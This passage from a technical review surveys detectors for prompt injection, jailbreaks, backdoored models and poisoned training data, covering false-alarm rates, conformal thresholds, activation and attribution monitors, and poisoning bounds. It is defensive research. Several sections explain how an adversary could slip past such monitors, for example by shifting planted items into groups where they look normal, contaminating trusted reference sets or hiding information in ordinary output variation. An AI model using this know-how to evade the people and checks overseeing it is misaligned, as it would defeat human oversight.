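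Classifiers trained to recognise attacks also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt injection detectors on ordinary text and on tool outputs, the records and confirmations that software returns to an AI agent. The table shows how often one of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged harmless items. The figure for README files is calculated from the detector's average over the first three kinds of text.

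| Harmless text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% |
| Business emails | 1.2% |
| README files | about 10% |
| Tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents | 30.1% |
| Tool outputs in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents | 66.9% |

Another detector flagged a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence. Such errors accumulate because an agent needs several tool outputs to finish a task, and one flag can stop the task. AgentDojo tasks used 3.5 outputs on average. If flags were independent, a false positive rate of 30.1% per output would stop about 71% of harmless tasks, and Liu measured 69.1%.

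Other detectors can screen tool outputs with few false alarms. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged no harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench. The background was the same for both detectors, so ProtectAI v2's false alarms came from what it had learned. Training on agent data isn't necessary to avoid them, since two detectors from Meta without such training also flagged less than 1% of the harmless outputs.

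In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) disguised 100 harmless requests in the same ways as jailbreaks, for instance by encoding them or translating them into less common languages. Dedicated jailbreak detectors had a mean false positive rate above 25% on these prompts. General-purpose language models used as judges had a lower median rate. The dedicated detectors seem to rely heavily on a prompt's form, which is a poor sign of an attack when honest users also write in unusual forms.

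A difference between languages can also have the opposite effect. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a detector that flags prompts resembling known English attacks. In one test, with the same cutoff for both languages, the detector flagged 63% of harmless English prompts but only 23% of harmless Russian ones. It also caught fewer of the unsafe prompts in Russian, 65% compared with 95% in English.

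### How an average hides a group

Suppose 90% of a model's traffic is chat, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and 10% is code, with a rate of 8.2%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%.

The monitor wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 100 overall, but about one in 12 among code prompts. An operator who looks only at the overall rate would miss this difference. Out of a million harmless prompts, the monitor flags 1,800 from chat and 8,200 from code, so the people who check the flags will spend most of their time on code.

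The average can also hide missed attacks. Suppose anomaly scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and code scores are 1.5 higher on average. These false positive rates then correspond to a cutoff 2.9 above the chat average. If scores for planted chat prompts have the same standard deviation and a mean 4 above the chat average, the monitor catches 87% of them. To lower the false positive rate for code to 1%, the operator would have to raise the cutoff to 3.8, and the monitor would then catch only 57% of the planted chat prompts.

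### What a conformal threshold guarantees

An operator can choose a threshold using a calibration set, which is a sample of ordinary items. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for giving predictions a guaranteed error rate, provides an exact rule. To allow a false positive rate of α with n calibration items, the operator:

1. computes the anomaly score of every calibration item;
2. sorts the scores from lowest to highest;
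3. takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold;
4. flags any new item with a higher score.

With 999 calibration items and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new ordinary item from the same traffic as the calibration items is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only lower this rate. The argument works for any distribution of scores, including one with long tails, but for α = 1% it needs at least 99 calibration items.

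The guarantee covers an item drawn at random from all traffic, averaged over the possible calibration sets, but not an item drawn from code alone. Code tends to score high, so a code prompt is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking and lands in the top ten more than 1% of the time. The monitor with false positive rates of 0.2% and 8.2% satisfies a 1% guarantee exactly. Bi and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee for the average of a population from a statement about a particular group.

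The guarantee also depends on the traffic staying the same. If code grew from 10% to 30% of traffic while the false positive rate in each group stayed fixed, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 2.6%. The guarantee does not cover the true positive rate, so a detector that scored every item at random would satisfy it while catching 1% of attacks.

### Distance between activations

A monitor can also measure the activity that an input produces inside a model. The operator runs the model on trusted inputs, records the activations of one layer, and computes their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new input with activations h gets the squared Mahalanobis distance

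D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This measure accounts for how much trusted inputs vary in each direction, as SPECTRE's whitening does and plain distance does not. A small deviation in a stable activation can therefore count for more than a large one in a variable activation.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared plain distance with Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, using text embeddings as features. The AUROC was 0.733 for plain distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

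Mahalanobis distance corrects for natural variation, but it adds up deviations in every direction, including many that the planted content doesn't affect. With 1,024 normally distributed features, ordinary inputs have an average D² of 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. At a 1% false positive rate, planted inputs have to be shifted by about 10 standard deviations for the monitor to catch half of them. A detector that measured only the direction of the shift would catch half of them at a shift of 2.3 standard deviations.

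Ganguly and colleagues then built a detector that compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours among safe prompts. They trained it only on safe text, mostly general requests in English, and reported an AUROC above 0.99 for harmful requests about code and steady results across more than 14 languages. But the safe prompts in these tests came from the same general collection as the training data. A detector that flagged all code would also have done well, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms on harmless code or on harmless prompts in Hindi. In a harder test, where the safe prompts looked risky, the detector had to flag 22% to 25% of them to catch 95% of the harmful prompts.

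### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Sometimes an output looks normal but the model has arrived at it in an unusual way. An image classifier might label a picture "aeroplane" because it shows wings, or because it contains a backdoor trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that the model produced for an unusual reason. It requires a set of trusted inputs that the model handles in the normal way, but not a full explanation of how the model works.

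Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. Their method has four steps:

1. Change the model's parameters slightly, many times over, while keeping them close to their trained values. The experiments used 1,000 to 2,000 such changes.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how improbable the changed model finds the answer that the original model gave.
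3. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input rise and fall together with those on each trusted example.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

A change that damages the network's ability to recognise wings raises the loss on all normal pictures of aeroplanes, so their losses are correlated. A picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger is sensitive to different changes. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on parameters that barely affect normal inputs, since otherwise it would reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to analyse fully.

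They tested the method on backdoored image classifiers, using four datasets and seven attacks, with planted examples making up 5% of the training data. A defence scores higher for stopping the backdoor and lower for reducing accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because each detector used whichever threshold gave it the best result. When planted examples made up only 0.1% of the training data, the gap was much smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59.

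The version that averages over all trusted images scored 0.976 on traffic signs but only 0.784 on Tiny-ImageNet, which covers 200 kinds of object. One would expect this drop if variety among the trusted images weakens the average correlation. Another version, which compares the image with each class separately and also uses the size of the losses, scored 0.914 on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how the detector used the background.

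On language models, Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that examine activations, including Mahalanobis distance. Each had the same trusted data. The table gives AUROC.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker in the prompt, 2-billion-parameter model | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker in the prompt, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
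| User's biography mentions a particular occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed marker, with activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The occupation trigger is the most relevant to the effect of the background, because every prompt in that test included a biography, where mentioning an occupation is ordinary. Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing, but the attribution method still separated the two groups almost completely.

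These near-perfect scores call for some caution, because the method measures the loss on the response and may have detected the unusual output as well as the unusual mechanism behind it. Every triggered response was the same short hostile sentence, which a simple text search could find, while normal responses were helpful answers. The image tests don't have this weakness, because triggered and normal pictures can receive the same label. Another experiment, on models that follow different rules for different personas, also suggests that the method can distinguish mechanisms.

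The method relies on the trusted set being clean. Keenan and colleagues mixed images containing the backdoor's own trigger into the trusted set for CIFAR-10. The version that compares classes separately had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean set, 0.968 when 2% of the set was contaminated, and 0.878 at 5%. The AUROC of the version that averages over the whole set fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Detection probably got worse because some trusted images now responded to the parameter changes in the same way as triggered test images. The trusted set held 2,500 images in ten classes, so if all the contaminated images counted towards the target class, 5% of the set would be about a third of that class. Mixing in images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

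The method's speed also limits where operators can use it. It took about 12 seconds per item for the 2-billion-parameter language model and 26 seconds for the larger one, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a low threshold first and applying theirs only to the items it flags. That would save time, but any attack the fast detector missed would never reach the slower one.

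### Tasks with one right answer and open-ended tasks

Open-ended prompts probably left more room for bias in fine-tuning data, and they also make a model's outputs harder to monitor, because many different answers are acceptable. An operator can check the sum of a column of figures directly, without an anomaly score. But a cover letter can be written in so many ways that any particular version is improbable, so a low probability is not evidence that something is wrong.

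Suppose 1,000 letters are equally good and an adversary has made the model always write the same one. An operator who doesn't know which letter the adversary chose can learn nothing from seeing it once, since a normal model might have written it too. Ten outputs would be enough to detect the change, because they would all be identical, while ten letters from a normal model would include a repeat less than 5% of the time. More generally, an adversary can hide information in ordinary variation, up to the entropy of that variation, and checks that examine one item at a time will miss it.

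Most tests of output filters involve much clearer cases. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, the best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms. The prompts were all unambiguously harmful or harmless, and the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because the filters classify content by subject and intent. A filter could do very well on this benchmark and still miss a deliberately wrong answer on a harmless subject.

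Many real tasks produce output that is partly checkable and partly open-ended. For example, an operator can test a program's results against known answers, but many programs with different methods, names and comments can pass the same tests.

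## Comparing each item with a narrower group or a trusted sample

The main remedy for a diverse background is to compare each item with similar items. An operator can judge a code prompt against other code prompts instead of against all traffic, much as a steganography analyst can train a detector on the closest cover source.

The benefit depends on how the background's variance divides. For any way of sorting items into groups,

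total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means.

In the running example's wide background, the variance is 9. Suppose differences between groups account for 8 of this and differences within groups account for 1, and that planted items again have 3 added. If the detector compares each item with the whole collection, the best test catches 9% of planted items at a 1% false positive rate, as before. If it first subtracts the average of each item's own group, the remaining standard deviation is 1, as in the narrow background, and the best test catches 75% at the same false positive rate.

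If the split is reversed, so that only 1 of the 9 units of variance lies between groups, subtracting the group average raises detection only from 9% to 10%. Grouping therefore helps substantially only when the groups account for much of the variation in the feature the detector measures. A steganography detector could gain a great deal from sorting photographs by processing history but would gain little from sorting them by subject.

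### The cost of small groups

A detector has to estimate each group's average from clean items. With n clean items, the estimate has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between a new ordinary item and the estimated average has a variance of 1 + 1/n. The table gives the share of planted items caught at a 1% false positive rate. In the middle column, the detector has the correct spread within groups, and in the last column, it estimates the spread from the same n items.

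| Clean items in the group | Only the average is estimated | Average and spread are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | not possible |
| 4 | 64% | 24% |
| 10 | 70% | 54% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% |

Comparing against even one clean item from the right group works far better than comparing against the whole collection, which gave 9%. Small groups do worse mostly because the spread has to be estimated from few items. If the groups have similar spreads, a defender can avoid this problem by estimating a single spread from all of them together.

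Grouping can also make detection worse when the groups barely differ. If the group averages have a variance of only 0.1, ignoring the groups catches 70% of planted items, while comparing each item with a single clean item from its group catches 42%. Partial pooling, which Bi and colleagues describe as a compromise, pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has little data. It catches 71% here, and 44% when the variance between groups is 8 and each group has one clean item, slightly more than the alternatives in both cases.

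Thresholds raise the same problem. In the earlier example of chat and code traffic, a single threshold gave false positive rates of 0.2% for chat and 8.2% for code. An operator can bring both rates to 1% by running the conformal procedure separately in each group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The detection rate for planted chat prompts then rises from 87% to 95%. If planted code prompts score 4 above the code average, their detection rate falls from over 99% to 95%.

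*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows the effect in particle physics. Ordinary data should have an average p-value of 0.5. When all the data shared one calibration, the average ranged from 0.66 in the lowest of six energy-like bins to 0.33 in the highest. Calibrating each bin separately kept the average at 0.5 in all six.

Each group now needs its own calibration items. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) recommends about 100 per group for a stable threshold, but that is too few for a 1% false positive rate. With 99 items, the threshold is the highest score among them, and about one group in seven would have a true false positive rate above 2%. With 999 items, about one in 200 would. The paper suggests merging similar groups when data is scarce, but the guarantee then covers only the merged group as a whole.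 *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) instead uses partial pooling, which moves the thresholds of small groups towards the overall one.

### When planted items become the norm

The 20 planted items in the running example barely move the average of the whole collection. But if they all fall in one group of 30, they raise that group's average by 2, so they stand only 1 above it and detection drops back to 9%. In general, if planted items make up a share f of the group, the remaining shift is 3(1 − f). A detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low values would do worse still, flagging about 28% of the group's ordinary items and 6% of the planted ones.

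Using the median instead of the average helps while planted items are a minority of the group. Once they are the majority, the median lies among them too. A narrower group has fewer items, so an adversary needs to plant fewer to reach a majority.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, avoid relying on the average of a suspect class. They ask whether the class looks like one group or two. Their method assumes that an image's representation inside the network is the sum of a part specific to its class and a part for ordinary variation, such as lighting or pose, and that this variation has the same distribution in every class. It has four steps:

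1. Use a clean sample to estimate the covariance S of the ordinary variation, pooling all classes.
2. Fit each class with a single centre μ.
3. Fit it again with two centres, assigning each image to one of them.
4. Add up how much closer the images are to their centres in the second fit, measuring distance with S⁻¹, and flag classes where the improvement is far above the median class.

Tang and colleagues tried this on a backdoor whose trigger works only on images from one class, which makes the planted images' representations resemble ordinary ones. On a set of traffic signs, with thresholds at which each method caught 95% of poisoned classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes, while their method flagged 0.15%. Their method also found the poisoned classes in ImageNet and in a large collection of faces, so it is not limited to small, uniform datasets.

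Pooling the covariance lets the method work with a small clean sample. A sample equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough, even when 17% of the images in the sample were contaminated. The main weakness is the assumption that all classes vary alike. A clean class with two well-separated subtypes might also fit two centres much better than one. The comparison with the median class can also fail when many classes are poisoned. With a clean sample of 1%, the method began to miss poisoned classes when the adversary targeted eight or more. If more than half the classes are poisoned, the median class is itself poisoned.

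### Dividing out general statistics

Sometimes there are no obvious groups, but items differ in some general property unrelated to planting. For example, code has a higher perplexity than chat. One solution is to compare the item's probability under a model of ordinary data with its probability under a cruder model that captures only such general properties.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* after finding that raw probability could perform worse than chance. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and used it to detect handwritten digits. The network gave the digits a higher probability than the clothes, so ranking images by low probability had an AUROC of only 0.089, where chance is 0.5.

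This was mostly because digits have more empty space around them than clothes do, and the black pixels in that space are easy to predict. The share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability. In an invented example, a picture has 784 pixels, and the network gives each black one a log probability of −0.1.

| Picture | Black pixels | Other pixels | Log probability, ordinary model | Log probability, crude model | Difference |
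|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 400 | 384 at −2 each | −808 | −1,192 | 384 |
| Digit | 640 | 144 at −3 each | −496 | −496 | 0 |

The digit's strokes are harder to predict than the shirt's fabric, but they cover so few pixels that the digit has the higher total. The crude model assigns −0.1 to each black pixel and −3 to every other pixel. Subtracting its total cancels the black pixels' contribution and leaves only the advantage gained from learning about clothes.

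In symbols, the score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

and a low value marks an outlier. To train the crude model p₀, Ren and colleagues used the same data after replacing a random fraction of the pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the detailed patterns but leaves the general statistics roughly intact. (The ideal likelihood ratio test compares ordinary items with planted ones, whereas p₀ requires no planted examples.)

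| Ordinary data | Outliers | AUROC, raw probability | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The bacteria test is the closest of these to detecting planted content, because the outliers are the same kind of thing as the ordinary items, and it gave the weakest result. New bacteria were harder to detect when they were genetically closer to the known ones. The ratio also cancels any difference that both models account for equally well, which an adversary could exploit. In the DNA data, the score hardly depended on the proportion of the letters G and C, so it would probably miss a planted sequence that was unusual only in that proportion.

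Later researchers disagreed about both the cause of the problem and how to fix it. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objected that the ratio has two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the general statistics equally well. Its method instead corrects for an image's complexity, without training a second model. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that in high dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For 1,000 independent normal features, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 32 standard deviations away from it. Their method therefore flags items whose probability is either too high or too low.

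*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reproduced the problem with raw probability in a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator than the models of 2019. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), deliberately making a simple model of image features less accurate steadily improved its detection of outliers. But *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) matched the leading methods by applying a good probability model to the features of a pretrained network instead of to pixels. A better model of the background therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, and the choice of features may matter more. Using a ratio instead requires a second model, which *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes is not always easy to construct.

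### Trusted samples that are too small or contaminated

Many defences compare suspect data with a reference set verified as clean. They assume sets of 100 to 10,000 images. *De-Pois* (2021) trains a model on trusted data and flags items that fit it badly. When the trusted data shrank from 5% of the dataset to 0.5%, the average F1 score fell from about 90% to 70%. Results also worsened when the trusted data lacked some classes. Accuracy was about 6 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. This gap is consistent with small groups making detection harder, because the same number of trusted images leaves far fewer for each class.

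A contaminated reference set can be worse than one that is too small. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added planted or mislabelled images to the reference sets of five defences.

| Defence | Contaminated share | Result with a clean set | Result with a contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1% | 99.95% of planted images caught | 3.11% caught |
| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models | 1% | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
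| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 0.8% | Backdoor works 13% of the time | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 3% | Backdoor works 19% of the time | 63% |
| MW-Net, which corrects for wrong labels | 20% | Model accuracy 91% | 82% |

The first row shows the effect of one planted image among 100. Zeng and colleagues conclude that less than 1% contamination is enough to ruin these defences, but this claim is too strong for the last two. Sensitivity seems to depend on how a defence uses the sample. Tang and colleagues found that a few bad images barely change a covariance averaged over all classes. However, a single bad image can be enough to make a classifier treat the trigger as normal. The functional attribution method for monitoring models fell between these extremes.

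Checking the sample by eye is unreliable. Han and colleagues point out that professional inspectors in the META-SIFT study missed over 86% of planted images with slightly altered pixels and correct labels.

When a defender uses the reference set only to choose a threshold, contamination usually causes missed detections, not false alarms. Suppose 3% of the set is planted and those items have the highest scores. The top 1% then consists entirely of planted items, and a threshold set there misses about two thirds of new planted items. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect of contamination on six image datasets with a target false positive rate of 1%. At 3% contamination, the actual false positive rate was 0.5%, and a threshold from a clean set would have caught about 1.55 times as many outliers.

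They compared three ways to repair the set. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% without checking raised the false positive rate to 2.7%, because it also deleted unusual but legitimate items. Checking 50 random items and keeping only the clean ones caught nothing, because a set that small can't support a 1% threshold. The best use of 50 checks was to inspect the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the confirmed outliers, which raised detection to 1.52 times its level with the contaminated set. This method relies on outliers scoring higher than ordinary items. An adversary who can make planted items score low would keep them out of the 50, and could push the false positive rate above its target.

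### Verified examples of both kinds

Anyone who inspects data carefully enough to certify clean items may also find planted ones. Most defences don't use the planted items, but SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, uses two of them along with 20 verified clean images.

It begins with a network that turns an image into a list of 256 numbers. Han and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, which contained no planted images, to place pictures of the same class close together. For each suspect image, they then compute its similarity s_j to every verified image j, and from these the score

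ĝ = Σ exp(τs_j) g_j / Σ exp(τs_j),

where g_j is 1 for a verified planted image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the suspect image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. If its similarity to the two planted examples is 0.6, its score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it. If that similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.83 and SAGE removes it. Because clean examples outnumber planted ones by ten to one, SAGE removes an image only if it resembles the planted examples considerably more than the clean ones.

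Besides the four backdoor attacks, Han and colleagues tested three attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Each dataset of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contained 500 planted ones. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 planted images. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. After this removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. Discarding the 1,000 images that META-SIFT trusted least removed at most 105 of the 500 planted ones, but META-SIFT is designed to select a clean subset, not to find every planted image.

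SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, finding 126 of 250 planted images. The attack's success rate fell from six in 20 trials to two in 20. The greater variety of classes may explain the weaker result, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the network attacked.

Changing the clean examples gives the clearest evidence about the background. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the clean examples included the same number from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. With random clean examples, it also needed about five planted examples instead of two to find most of the other planted images. If the verified set has no clean frog, an ordinary frog may resemble a planted image more than anything else in the set.

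With verified planted examples, the detector can also check for specific differences instead of treating every departure from normal as suspicious, which brings SAGE closer to signature detection. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could make planted images less alike, but they didn't test this or the effect of a planted image among the 20 clean ones.

### When grouping only moves the blind spot

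An adversary may be able to change the features that assign an item to a group. In the example with a variance of 8 between groups, suppose planting adds 3 to an item and also moves it to a group whose average is 3 higher. The item is then ordinary for its new group, so a detector that compares items only within groups flags 1% of such items, the same as its false positive rate. A detector that ignores the groups catches 9%. The ideal test, which also accounts for how common each group is, catches only about 10%.

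Moving an item into a different group can also expose it. When an adversary relabels a picture of a car as a cat, comparing it with the rest of the cat class makes it easier to find. Detection depends on whether the item's other features are common in its new group.

Comparing each item with a cluster that an algorithm found in the suspect data is especially risky. Planted items may form their own cluster, where each one looks normal and only the cluster's size or isolation could reveal them. Bi and colleagues also warn that testing for differences between clusters on the same data used to find them exaggerates those differences.

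Grouping restores detection when planted items stay in groups where ordinary items outnumber them and there is enough clean data to learn what is normal for each group. Groups are safest when they are based on features the adversary can't control. For example, an operator monitoring an AI agent can group tool outputs by the tool that returned them, because the operator's own software records which tool ran.

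A defender who is unsure can compare each item with both its group and the whole collection, allowing a false positive rate of 0.5% for each test. In the running example, this catches at least 66% of planted items that stay in their own group, but only about 6% of those that move to a group where they fit.

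## Predicting where a detector will miss

Before any attack, a defender can run a detector on ordinary data to find out which items it wrongly flags. For example, *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor monitor in which a small model predicts the next words of a larger one. The monitor flags a query when the larger model rejects many of the predictions. In 1,200 clean queries, the share of accepted predictions correlated with answer length (0.53), so false alarms fell mostly on short answers.

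Misses are harder to predict, because they also depend on what the adversary plants. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) splits the total variation distance between backdoored and ordinary data into contributing factors. But defining the backdoored distribution requires knowing how the adversary adds the trigger, which inputs the trigger works on and which label it produces. A defender rarely knows any of this in advance.

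The shape of the clean data still helps predict where a detector will miss. Abecidan and colleagues used it to predict regret between image sources without any labels. Other researchers have used it to predict when anomaly scores become unreliable, how much damage planted examples can do, and which triggers will work.

### Measuring overlap between neighbours

Researchers often test anomaly detectors by treating one class of a labelled dataset as the anomaly and the other classes as normal. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, propose a way to tell beforehand whether such a test will give meaningful results. They compute a quantity called neighbourhood class leakage:

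1. Represent each image as a vector, using either its pixels or a compressed code from a neural network.
2. For each image, find the k images with the closest vectors.
3. Calculate the share of those neighbours that belong to a different class.
4. Average this share over all images.

If seven of a cat picture's ten nearest neighbours are not cats, its leakage is 0.7. With ten equally common classes, the average leakage is 0 if the classes are completely separate and about 0.9 if they are completely mixed.

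High leakage can make an anomaly detector rank items backwards. Suppose a feature of the normal images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while the held-out class has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores images by their distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.20, because the held-out images usually lie closer to 0 than the normal ones. Reversing the score would fix this, but the detector would then misrank a class at the edge, so a defender who doesn't know what the anomaly will be can't tell which direction to use.

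Ascárate and colleagues held out each class in turn and trained three standard detectors on the rest. The table averages the results over the detectors. The last column gives the share of held-out classes for which the score did not clearly go in its more common direction, including those with an AUROC near 0.5.

| Dataset | Features | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | No clear agreement on direction |
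|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Compressed code | 0.23 | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed code | 0.79 | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette (ImageNet photographs) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette (ImageNet photographs) | Compressed code | 0.84 | 50% | 63% |

Leakage clearly separates the pictures of clothes from the two collections of photographs, where the detectors failed far more often. But it is a coarse predictor, since the two versions of Fashion-MNIST had almost the same leakage, yet rankings were reversed for 23% of held-out classes in one and 3% in the other. Three datasets are also too few to establish how failure rises with leakage.

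*How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) had already described the same calculation for single items, under the name k-Disagreeing Neighbors, as a measure of how hard an item is to classify.

The anomalies in these tests were natural classes, so the results are only limited evidence about planted content. A trigger can move an image into a region with no other data even when the natural classes are thoroughly mixed, and an ordinary-looking trigger can go undetected in a dataset whose classes are well separated. Ascárate and colleagues say that low leakage doesn't guarantee good detection. Detection also depends on which features the detector uses. In some experiments, spectral filters removed every planted image from CIFAR-10 despite its high leakage, but they used a trained network's activations instead of pixels.

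Overlap in the data doesn't rule out detection by other means either. Keenan and colleagues derive a condition their attribution method needs: trusted examples must correlate more strongly with clean inputs than with anomalous ones. This condition can hold even when the anomalous inputs overlap substantially with the trusted ones. But a defender needs anomalous inputs, not just clean data, to check it.

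### How much damage planted examples can do

Another approach is to predict the harm from planted examples that get past the detector. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, study attacks that try to raise a classifier's overall error rate, rather than plant a backdoor. A linear classifier computes w·x + b for each input x and chooses a class by the sign of the result, so only an input's position along w matters. They train a classifier on clean data and measure three quantities along its w:

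- The separability, Sep, is the distance between the averages of the two classes.
- The projected spread, SD, is the standard deviation within the classes.
- The projected constraint size, Size, is the distance between the lowest and highest values that a planted example may take. The limits can come from the data format, such as the range of a pixel, or from a filter.

Planted examples should do less damage when the classes are far apart compared with both the spread and the room available to the adversary. Part of the reasoning is an upper bound on the error rate after poisoning:

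error ≤ L + ε × ℓ(Size).

Here ε is the number of planted examples divided by the number of clean ones, L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, and ℓ(Size) is the loss on an example misclassified by a margin of Size. For hinge loss, a common choice for linear classifiers, ℓ(Size) is 1 + Size. If L = 0.05, ε = 3% and Size = 4, the error rate is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 20%. If Size is 100 instead, the bound is 308%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

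The table shows the most damage any of several known attacks did to a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when ε was 3%. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test examples that the clean classifier got right.

| Dataset | Error before the attack | Increase in error, percentage points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 0.24 |
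| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.7 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.1 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The most vulnerable dataset has by far the lowest ratios, and the two most resistant have the highest. The error before the attack is a much worse predictor of vulnerability, since the census records had the highest initial error but were hard to damage further.

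The ratios don't predict how large the damage will be. When Suya and colleagues added a filter to the Enron data, Sep/Size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to its value for the 4s and 9s. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, probably because the classes remained just as poorly separated relative to their spread. The evidence is mostly correlational, although in a preliminary experiment with pictures of trucks and ships, better features raised both ratios and reduced the damage.

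### Worst-case bounds

A dataset that resists every known attack could still be vulnerable to a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore bound the damage from all attacks on a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The filter removes examples that are too far from the centre of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class centres.

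Let F be the region that the filter permits. For any fixed classifier θ, define

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any point in F.

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted examples together, so its loss can't exceed that of any classifier θ on the same examples, which is at most U(θ). The defender can therefore search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The search repeatedly finds the most harmful permitted point for the current classifier and adjusts the classifier to handle it. These points also form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is not overly pessimistic.

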